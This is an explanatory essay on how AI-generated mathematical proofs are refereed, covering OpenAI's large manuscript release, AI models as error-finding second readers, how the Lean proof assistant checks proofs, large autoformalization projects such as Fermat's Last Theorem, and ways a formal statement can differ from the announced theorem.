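First Proof's second round gives a rough idea of how long a proper review would take. If its 30 referees each worked two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours on 39 solutions, or about 12 hours per solution, shared between two or three people.

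At that rate, 719 manuscripts would need about 8,850 hours. That is almost five years of work for one full-time referee, assuming 1,800 hours a year. A group of 30 people would need about 18 meetings like the one at Harvard. If nobody had to read the 300 manuscripts with Lean proofs for correctness, the remaining 419 would need about 5,200 hours, or nearly three years of one referee's time.

The true figure is probably higher. First Proof's solutions were at most 12 pages long, and each problem already had a human proof that an expert had checked. OpenAI's best-known manuscript, on the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long. At about an hour a page, it would take five weeks of full-time reading. Only a few specialists can judge each paper, and they may have several others from the same release to referee.

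Writing the results took far less time than checking them would. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Each family of results has about two manuscripts, so refereeing one family at First Proof's pace would take about 24 hours.

### How mathematicians received it

OpenAI had drawn on advice from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its members called the release "the beginning, not the completion" of the work. In guidelines issued a week earlier, they had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI disclosed average computing costs and published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

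The guidelines also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use, because the panel feared that laboratories with private models would get ahead of the rest of the field. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined, saying such tests help it develop tools for science. The panel's concern about who gets to do mathematics is serious, but it has no bearing on whether a given proof is correct.

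Other critics objected to the burden of checking. Kevin Buzzard said mathematicians could read work that might be wrong, wait for someone else to read it, or wait for a Lean proof. Brendan Hassett of Brown University said the manuscript he was best placed to judge made little sense on a quick read. Several mathematicians worried about doctoral students whose thesis problems might have been solved overnight. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying mathematicians had not asked for the work.

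In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that OpenAI's account of its procedure "would never pass peer review". He was right that an outsider could not reproduce the work from what OpenAI had disclosed. But he overstated his case when he complained that nobody knew anything about the failure rate, since OpenAI had given the number of problems it tried. A referee can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, so the missing details matter more for judging the model than the theorems.

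Defenders pointed to the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had thought the theorem on the zeta function was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems and called the solutions deeply creative. Both reactions are evidence that the results are interesting, but they came within days, too soon for either mathematician to have refereed the proofs.

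Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mocked the Association's statement by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted all those new identities. But he also thought that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better. He expected the new ideas to be useful once people understood them, and saw this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. On that view, people still have to spend hours understanding the manuscripts, even those that Lean has checked.

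### Outside experts with a Lean proof

The 199-page manuscript shows how a Lean proof changes an expert's job. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. All the zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the edge of the strip, and that region narrows further up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The usual estimate for the number of primes below x is therefore wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8).

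A referee working alone would have to follow 199 pages of number theory. With the Lean proof, the expert can start with the nine-line formal statement, which uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a mismatch. Someone outside OpenAI also reran the check of the formal proof. Software can check the proof line by line, while experts judge matters it cannot settle, such as whether the theorem matters, which ideas are new and whose earlier work deserves credit.

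Specialists could therefore comment on the theorem within days. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had expected anyone to prove without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues describe the main contribution as a way to make two existing methods work together. The theorem has since gained independent support from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released in November, which puts all of these zeros on the centre line and so implies OpenAI's bound.

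Experts have a harder job when the Lean proof is missing or covers only part of the argument. One of the release's most ambitious manuscripts claims to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. The paper is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, both of which Leech and colleagues listed as unconfirmed on October 10. A referee who approved all 62 pages would still have to check two more papers before anyone could rely on the theorem.

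### AI as a second reader

AI can also help check proofs that people wrote. On November 20, the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft was meant to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original conjecture to a family of related functions. Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, which they had found with the help of different AI models.

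At an hour a page, a referee would need almost six months of full-time work to read Masullo's draft once. The models helped readers find suspicious steps in an afternoon. Vakil's note does not settle whether Masullo can repair the draft. Alpöge's proof established that the hypothesis is true, but that does not settle the question either, because a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion, as Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem did.

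AI is more useful to a referee for raising objections than for giving approval. If a model points to a specific step and explains what is wrong with it, the author or an expert can check that step. A false alarm takes some time to check, but it does not put a false theorem into the literature. If the model finds nothing wrong, the referee has no specific step to check and cannot easily tell whether the proof is sound or the model missed an error.

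*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses First Proof's referee reports to test how well models find errors. It leaves out one system whose proofs contained too many errors, keeps only the solutions on which referees agreed, and merges repeated complaints into a single list of faults. A model reading the same solutions should find those faults. The models may search the web, but not First Proof's website or GitHub, where they could look up the referees' answers.

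*QEDBench* (2026) found that some models grade university-level proofs too generously, as earlier models did with the USAMO solutions. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave marks that were 0.36 too high on average, a large error given that human graders gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91.

Adding more AI readers does not always catch a flawed proof. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, trained from Nvidia's Nemotron models, that chose its own submissions for the 2026 IMO. Its solutions to problems 3 and 6 passed its internal checks, and a separate jury of AI models gave them credit, but the official graders gave each one point out of seven.

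## How Lean checks a proof and how long proofs are put into it

Human referees and AI graders have to judge whether a written step is convincing, while Lean checks a proof against a statement by fixed rules and gives the same result whoever wrote the proof. Lean can therefore check proofs that are far too long to read, as long as a person or an AI system first writes out every step.

### Statements as types

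In programming, an expression's type is the kind of thing it is. The expression 3 + 4 has the type "natural number", and a function that doubles numbers has the type "natural number to natural number". If a programmer gives that function a word instead of a number, the compiler reports an error before the program runs. It detects the mismatch from the types alone, without any information about what the program is for.

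Lean treats mathematical statements as types too. The statement 2 = 2 is a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type, which logicians call terms. The statement 2 = 3 is also a type, but it should have no terms, because nobody should be able to prove it. Proving a theorem means writing a term of the right type, and checking the proof means checking that the term has that type.

The same idea covers more complicated statements. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that something holds for every number n is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number.

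Bertrand Russell introduced types in 1903 to avoid a contradiction he had found in set theory. The contradiction comes from considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Hales explains that in a language with types, trying to define such a set is a syntax error. Most mathematicians learn set theory rather than type theory, but a 1997 paper by B. Werner shows how to translate between set theory and a system much like Lean's. Translating from that system into set theory requires some extra axioms about very large sets.

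### A theorem in two lines

Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, introduces Lean with a theorem that nobody doubts:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem `two_eq_two` so that later proofs can cite it. The statement comes after the colon, and the proof comes after `:=`. The word `by` means that the proof will consist of tactics, which are commands for building a term. While the author works, Lean displays the goal, which is what is left to prove. Here it is 2 = 2.

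The second line contains no proof. `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal, even a false one such as 2 = 3, so a theorem that depends on it is unproved. An author can use it to leave a gap and return to it later. If the author deletes `sorry` and writes nothing in its place, Lean reports an unsolved goal.

This version has a real proof:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The tactic `rfl` is short for "reflexivity", the rule that everything equals itself. It produces a term whose type has the form a = a. Lean accepts this term as a proof of 2 = 2 because the type matches the statement when a is 2. No choice of a matches 2 = 3, so Lean reports an error. `rfl` also proves 2 + 2 = 4, because Lean can replace the numbers and the plus sign with their definitions, which turns both sides into the number four steps after zero.

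An author can also write the term directly, without tactics. This theorem says that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

```
theorem swap_pair (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line lets P and Q be any statements. The second is a function that takes a proof h of "P and Q", which is a pair, and returns the two halves in the opposite order. Lean checks that `h.2` is a proof of Q and `h.1` is a proof of P, so together they prove "Q and P". If the halves had not been swapped, the pair would have had the wrong type.

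### What has to be trusted

Lean separates finding a proof from checking it, much as anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying, however the factors were found. Tactics can be large, complicated programs that search a library or try many approaches. When they finish, they pass a term to the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects each formal proof. If a bug in a tactic produces a faulty term, the kernel should reject it.

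The same goes for proofs by AI. A language model's proof may contain guessed or misstated theorems, but the kernel still checks the resulting term against the statement, so nobody has to estimate how reliable the model is.

The kernel and the formal statement still have to be right. A bug in the kernel could let a false theorem through. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check the same proof with several programs. A person has to compare the formal statement with the theorem that the authors announced.

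### Why length matters less

The referees of the Kepler proof could not fully check its long run of similar inequalities, but a program checks every step in the same way, however long the proof is.

Once Lean has accepted a theorem, later proofs can cite it by name, and Lean uses only its statement when checking them. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) compare a theorem to a function in a program, which other programmers can use without reading its code. A very long proof can therefore be split into many short ones. The 13 million lines of Anthropic's Fermat proof are divided among 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, an average of about 23 lines each.

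At 45 lines to a page, those 13 million lines would fill about 290,000 pages. A referee who read one page an hour would need 160 years of full-time work. The kernel is much faster. De Moura reports that one of the new kernels checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

A human reader can then concentrate on the statement, which may be a single line. Checking it takes some training, though perhaps less than most people would expect. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that AI had formalized his own papers correctly. He describes himself as probably the worst student in the class. But he was already an expert on the theorems, and a reader from another field would find this harder. A short statement can also depend on many definitions, which the reader has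 to trust or check too.

### Mathlib and the cost of writing everything out

Mathlib supplies many of those definitions. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started it in 2017 from parts of Lean's core library. According to Hales, by October 2026 it had 2.5 million lines, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. Asher and Pellegrino count fewer theorems, definitions and similar items, 254,173 in total, because they leave out those that Lean generates automatically. Taylor says the library covers most undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of what graduate students learn.

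People review every contribution to Mathlib, including any drafted with help from AI. In *Growing mathlib*, Rothgang counts 53 reviewers, 26 of whom can accept contributions. Because the kernel checks the proofs, reviewers spend their time on what it can't check, such as whether a definition is the right one and whether a theorem is general enough to be useful.

Formal proofs are usually longer than written ones. The ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor, after N. G. de Bruijn, who created the early formal language Automath. *Univalent Foundations and the UniMath Library* (2017) quotes his observation that the ratio might be as high as 10 or 20 but stayed constant as he went further into a book. If the ratio is constant, a written proof ten times as long takes about ten times as much formal code.

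The factor varies a lot. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) cites typical values of 3 to 6 but reports at least 20 for one difficult proof. It calls the measure "highly inexact" because written proofs vary so widely in how much they leave out. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes a formal proof slightly shorter than the original, partly because others had already formalized the background theory. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports factors of around 1,000 for results about Turing machines, which need much tedious bookkeeping.

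Proofs written by AI tend to be long too. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, says that formalizing a 145-page paper of his took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of Lean. That is about 1,900 lines per page, or roughly 40 per printed line.

Much of this length comes from background that the original paper cites without proving. OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture relies on class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib did not contain. A formal proof that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while a complete one took 1.2 million (Asher 2026, *Formalize everything, now!*). Nearly all of the longer proof therefore establishes two results that number theorists already accepted.

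### From human labour to autoformalization

Until recently, people did this work by hand. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a difficult proof of his, and a team led by Johan Commelin finished in July 2022. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, cites this project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, as a case where the purpose really was to find out whether the proof was correct.

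Autoformalization is the translation of written mathematics into a formal language by AI. It improved very quickly between 2025 and 2026, and the amount of help it needed from people fell:

| Theorem | Announced | Lean code | Time | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | 25,000 lines | A few weeks | Outlines, and guidance when the AI got stuck |
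| Sphere packing in 8 dimensions | February 2026 | 80,000 lines, later 60,000 | 5 days to finish | A detailed plan, the definitions and the first 20,000 lines |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | March 2026 | About 120,000 lines | 2 weeks | The published paper |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | 13 million lines | 11 days | The one-line statement and occasional priorities |

According to the prime number theorem, the number of primes below x is approximately x divided by the natural logarithm of x, and the strong version also limits the error. The start-up Math, Inc. formalized it with an AI agent called Gauss. The company says Gauss wrote most of the statements and proofs, with "targeted human scaffolding". Hales calls the result only "quasi" autoformalization because people had to step in whenever Gauss got stuck.

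Sphere packing is the Kepler problem in other dimensions. Maryna Viazovska solved it in 8 dimensions in 2016, and soon afterwards in 24 with four colleagues. In 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then a student, began to formalize the 8-dimensional proof. Their team wrote a blueprint, a detailed written proof divided into small lemmas that volunteers could formalize separately. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) stresses that Gauss used both this blueprint and the team's Lean code. The team had expected to need another six months, and their two years of preparation made it possible to finish in five days.

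The 24-dimensional proof was a better test of whether Gauss could work without help. Gauss started from the published paper and searched the literature when it needed to. Hales says this proof was about 500,000 lines long and was later cut to 200,000. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) gives these figures for the 8- and 24-dimensional proofs together, and Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* puts the 24-dimensional part at about 120,000 lines.

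Hariharan's team was less pleased than the company. Math, Inc. had shared some early results in the autumn of 2025 and then stopped communicating. The team had also set aside part of the project for a student's thesis. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said that in the excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences.

The code was also hard to reuse. Some of Gauss's proofs ran to hundreds of lines, while others proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2 or repeated special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues report that cutting the code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it. These problems don't make the theorem any less certain.

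### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is an integer greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A reviewer had found a serious gap in his earlier version, and he spent a year repairing it. The proof is 129 pages long, but a formal version also has to include the earlier research that the proof cites.

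The main argument starts by supposing that a solution exists with a prime exponent. One can construct from it an elliptic curve called a Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a kind of highly symmetrical function. A theorem of Ken Ribet then shows that a related modular form would have to belong to a family that has no members, so the supposed solution cannot exist.

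According to Anthropic, its first attempts to formalize this proof failed because the AI agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The company then switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents could see which statements still needed a proof, work on several at once and search for earlier results by their plain-language descriptions.

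The run lasted from August 7 to August 17, 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote "no mathematics and no Lean" apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. They did sometimes tell the agents what to prove first. The agents also built on a great deal of earlier human work, including Mathlib and 106 files adapted from two other formalization projects.

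Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one reviewing agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. If nobody had noticed, agents would probably have wasted effort trying to prove the lemma, because the kernel should not accept a proof of a false lemma.

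Prove2Me checks theorems one at a time, assuming that the other theorems each proof cites are true. This allows circular reasoning: if theorems A and B cite each other, both can pass even though neither has a proof. Lean normally prevents this because a theorem can cite only what comes before it. Anthropic therefore planned a separate check of the whole tree, including that no chain of citations looped back on itself. It reports that the finished proof passed Lean's check and that a comparator, a tool that tests whether the proved theorem exactly matches a trusted formal statement, matched it to Mathlib's version.

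Kevin Buzzard, who was already leading a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, ran the code and the comparator himself. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, he notes that the main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. Other mathematicians had already formalized the cases of the smaller odd primes, so this leaves no gap.

Buzzard's project has about £1 million in public funding over five years. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, so Anthropic's proof goes much further in this respect. But Buzzard is continuing his project, and he is formalizing a more modern proof, adding basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and preparing an interactive document for exploring the argument. Anthropic's agents proved many background theorems only in the special cases they needed, and the company says that the code is not yet in a form that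 could be added to Mathlib.

He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true, and he thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about it from the formal proof. He was excited because the formal proof showed that AI could formalize thousands of pages of difficult research in under two weeks. If AI can do this, it can also formalize proofs that nobody has had time to read.

Cost may not be an obstacle for smaller projects. The Fermat run generated about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. But Anthropic's researchers also formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal subscriptions. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. *Prove2Me* (2026), the paper that introduced the platform, proposes pooling many volunteers' AI agents in the same way.

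### Should everything be formalized now?

On September 8, 2026, Jared Duker Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. He compares it to the Human Genome Project and estimates that it would take 10 billion lines, about 4,000 times the size of Mathlib, though nobody knows the true figure.

Asher supports the project mainly because of the work needed to formalize background theory. Each group now formalizes whatever its own theorem needs, often in a form that other groups cannot use. With a shared library, mathematicians would need to do that work only once. Asher also argues that machines can safely build only on results in formal code. Buzzard sees another benefit in finding papers that depend on unpublished results supposedly "known to the experts".

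Seven prominent members of the Lean community share this goal but object to rushing. They include Buzzard and Jeremy Avigad, the first person to use Lean apart from its creator. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formal code has little value if nobody uses it. They say that Hariharan's team eventually found it easier to discard Gauss's code and start again, with AI's help, than to clean it up. They also expect Anthropic's Fermat code to have little lasting value. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all," because an expensive failure could discourage good research and be hard to undo.

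In both of their examples, mathematicians already believed the theorem. Avigad had made the same point in *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026), where he called the sphere packing formalization "close to worthless" on its own because nobody had doubted Viazovska's result. Formalization is worth more when a theorem is new. Avigad and colleagues accept that Lean played an important part in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but the formal proof left little doubt that the result was correct.

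*Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) proposes that new libraries should build on Mathlib, avoid duplication, link to the published literature and review additions in public. It advises against accepting bad code in the hope of fixing it later. It does not ask for a long delay, since it estimates that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years. It supports two libraries written largely by AI, Formal Frontier and Tau Ceti. People decide what Tau Ceti should cover, while AI systems write the code and review one another's work.

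There is some evidence that AI-written libraries are harder to build on. Asher and Pellegrino compared four of them, including Tau Ceti, with three human-reviewed libraries, Mathlib and two smaller ones. In the AI-written libraries, 14 to 37% of theorems, definitions and similar items were private, meaning no other file can use them, compared with 1 to 4% in the human-reviewed ones. The AI-written proofs were also longer, and more often included the proof of a useful fact that could have been a separate lemma.

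That last difference may have more to do with purpose than with AI, because a collection of one-off proofs by Mathlib's own community shows the same pattern. Those proofs do not share the high rate of private items, however. Asher and Pellegrino have not shown that their measurements match what expert reviewers mean by quality.

Lichtman's supporters make a convincing case for a shared library, but the sphere packing project suggests that cleaning up code afterwards can take more work than writing it well. Messy code matters less for a single new theorem whose statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, because it can still prove the theorem. It matters much more when the statement uses definitions from an unreviewed library, because the kernel accepts any well-formed definition, even a badly chosen one, and every theorem that uses it may then mean something other than its name suggests.

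### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Buzzard sets out the questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed an AI's theorem. When he wrote it in November, nobody had yet answered all of them for many of the papers in OpenAI's October release, though he had no particular reason to expect any of those papers to fail.

A proof can pass some of these tests and fail others. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on a website that applied the tests to its 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 descriptions on the site overstated what the files proved.

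Buzzard's questions are:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that the authors claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the compiled code really prove that statement, without a hidden `sorry` or an unexpected axiom?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the checker?

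## Does the Lean statement say what was claimed?

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the announced theorem, which is Buzzard's first question, because its kernel accepts a correct proof of whatever statement the author wrote. AI models can help find differences, but the kernel can't check their answers, so people who know the mathematics still have to decide whether the statement matches the theorem.

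People who check the Lean statements usually have much less to read than a referee. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published a 249-page document with ten results, each with a Lean proof, and listed the Lean names of the twelve main theorems. A reader who trusts the kernel therefore has twelve statements to check, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a technology company's blog, points out. OpenAI recorded the review status as "agent-reviewed", so outside mathematicians still had to check those statements.

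### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Buzzard's example on Xena looks at first like Fermat's Last Theorem. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, and for them this is the right theorem. In Lean, ℕ also contains 0, so a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 give a counterexample. There are others with a single zero, such as 0³ + 5³ = 5³.

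The code compiles anyway, because a false statement is still a well-formed statement, just as 2 = 3 is. The corrected version requires a, b and c to be positive:

```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ,
    a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

An author can also change the variables' type. *Proof Assistant Projects* reproduces Lean code from Buzzard's Fermat project, including a version of the statement where a, b and c have type ℕ+, the positive whole numbers, so it needs no extra conditions.

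This kind of mistake wastes effort, but it can't lead to a false announcement if the kernel is sound. A system that tried to prove the statement would probably find the counterexample and expose the error.

### Statements that are too easy

A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because a proof may then exist. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean, which Google DeepMind maintains, and gives examples of errors that contributors have fixed. One was in the definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd:

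```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The polynomial x + 1 should satisfy this definition, since both its coefficients are 1. But in Mathlib every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients above its highest power are 0. The coefficient of x² in x + 1 is therefore 0, which is even. The same happens for every other polynomial, so none satisfies the definition.

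Under the original definition, any theorem that begins "for every polynomial with only odd coefficients" is true, because no polynomial meets the definition. Lean would accept a proof that all such polynomials have exactly a hundred roots. The contributors repaired the definition by replacing `∀ i : ℕ` with `∀ i ≤ f.natDegree`, which covers coefficients only up to the highest power.

Sometimes the written problem is itself flawed, and a faithful Lean translation has the same flaw. Erdős problem 728 concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. An early formal version asked whether, for any positive numbers ε and C, such numbers exist with a and b both greater than εn and a + b greater than n + C log n. This is trivial when ε is less than 1, because one can take a = n and any b greater than both εn and C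 log n. Both products are then n! b!, so the first divides the second.

The written problem lacked an upper limit on a + b, and the corrected version adds a + b < n + C′ log n. With a = n, b must now be greater than εn and less than C′ log n, which is impossible when C′ is smaller than ε. Barreto and Price's solution to this problem did not depend on the shortcut.

### Problem 124, November 2025

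On November 30, 2025, Lean users learned that Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, had solved Erdős problem 124 by itself. In their online discussion, archived as *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied about two and a half hours later that the proof was correct, but that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions of the question that Erdős had asked.

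Both versions start from whole numbers d₁ < d₂ < … < d_r, all at least 3, for which 1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(d_r − 1) is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The easier question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum a₁ + … + a_r, where the digits of each aᵢ in base dᵢ are all 0 or 1.

The problem has a short answer. A number whose digits in base d are all 0 or 1 is a sum of different powers of d, so one can list the powers of all the bases together in order of size. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. By Brown's criterion, every positive whole number is a sum of entries, each used at most once, if no entry exceeds the total of the earlier ones by more than 1.

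To check this, let x be any entry, and let 1, d, …, d^(m−1) be the powers of d below x. They add up to (d^m − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1) because d^m is at least x. Adding the totals for all the bases gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

In the harder version, from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, each chosen number must also be divisible by d^k for some fixed k ≥ 1, and the bases must have no common factor. The divisibility condition removes the 1s from the list. For 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, the list begins with 3, so the criterion fails at the first term.

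Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the harder question in mind when he wrote the easier one in two problem collections in 1997. The formal statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it. The current entry in Google DeepMind's collection, *Erdős Problem 124*, states the two versions as separate theorems and credits Aristotle only with the easier one.

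A single ambiguous word can also produce two theorems with opposite answers. Problem 741 asks about the density of a set of whole numbers, which is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to the set. If the share has no limit, mathematicians can use the upper density, which is the highest value the share keeps approaching, or the lower density, which is the lowest. Adamczewski and Bloom report that DeepMind's agent disproved the first part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density remains open. Bloom's site marks the problem as solved, but readers can't tell which version was solved without knowing which density the formal statement used.

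### Thousands of lines beneath one statement

Anyone who knows some Lean can read Buzzard's Fermat example because it uses only numbers, powers and inequalities. Much of modern mathematics uses objects that Mathlib doesn't yet contain, so an author must define them before stating a theorem about them.

The Hodge conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is an extreme case. It is about which topological features of a space defined by polynomial equations come from smaller pieces that are also defined by polynomial equations. In November 2026, a proposed formal statement of it for Formal Conjectures relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code, not counting any proof of the conjecture. Part of that code defines the cycle class map, which links the smaller pieces to the topology of the whole space. A reader has to check the definitions in this code to know whether the statement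 is the Hodge conjecture.

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), from the AI company Axiom, announced a Lean version of the existing proof that classifies the finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and reverse, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification is a complete list of them, and proving it took about 100 mathematicians roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom formalized the proof in 24 days with dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

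The formal statement takes up five lines of a file in Tau Ceti, the AI-written library. That file imports more than 250,000 lines of code. Buzzard counts about 5,600 of those lines as essential because they contain the definitions. Most of the difficulty comes from the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family and need separate definitions. In November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions of these groups carefully.

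Lean users had discussed this two years earlier. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), Johan Commelin argued that people should still write the classification's formal statement themselves, even if they left the proofs to AI. Mario Carneiro complained about definitions that are technically true but unhelpful, such as "the group which is simple and has order" some enormous number (a group's order is its number of elements). Such a definition doesn't show how to build the group, and it makes sense only if exactly one simple group has that order.

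### What a proof reveals about its statement

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof itself by far the strongest evidence that its formal statement is right. If a mistake in the definition of a sporadic group had made the code describe some other group, the real one would be missing from the list. The formal theorem would then be false, and the agents could not have proved it unless Lean had a bug.

The argument works only for mistakes that make a theorem false. If the list contained an extra group that isn't simple, "every finite simple group is on the list" would still be true. If one definition in the list were so loose that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivially true. To detect an extra entry, someone would also have to prove that every group on the list is simple.

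*Formal Conjectures* reports an audit in which reviewers examined 100 formal statements and found 14 that did not match their sources. A proof would have ruled out only four of these errors, because those statements were impossible to prove as written. Of the other ten, seven had changed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the intended problem, and three were weaker than the intended claim.

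The length of a proof can also help show whether the formal statement is right. Axiom's agents needed 43.1 million lines to prove a theorem with a famously long proof, which makes it unlikely that a bad definition had made the theorem trivial. A proof of a few lines for a famous open problem should make a reader suspicious. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's automated prover, regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find that the formal statement was wrong.

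### Lean code for a smaller theorem

A formal statement can also be correct and fully proved without being the main theorem of the accompanying paper. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release of October 2026. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The company had published some Lean code with each of these papers, and in some cases the code proved only intermediate results. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI released everything before some of the formalizations were finished.

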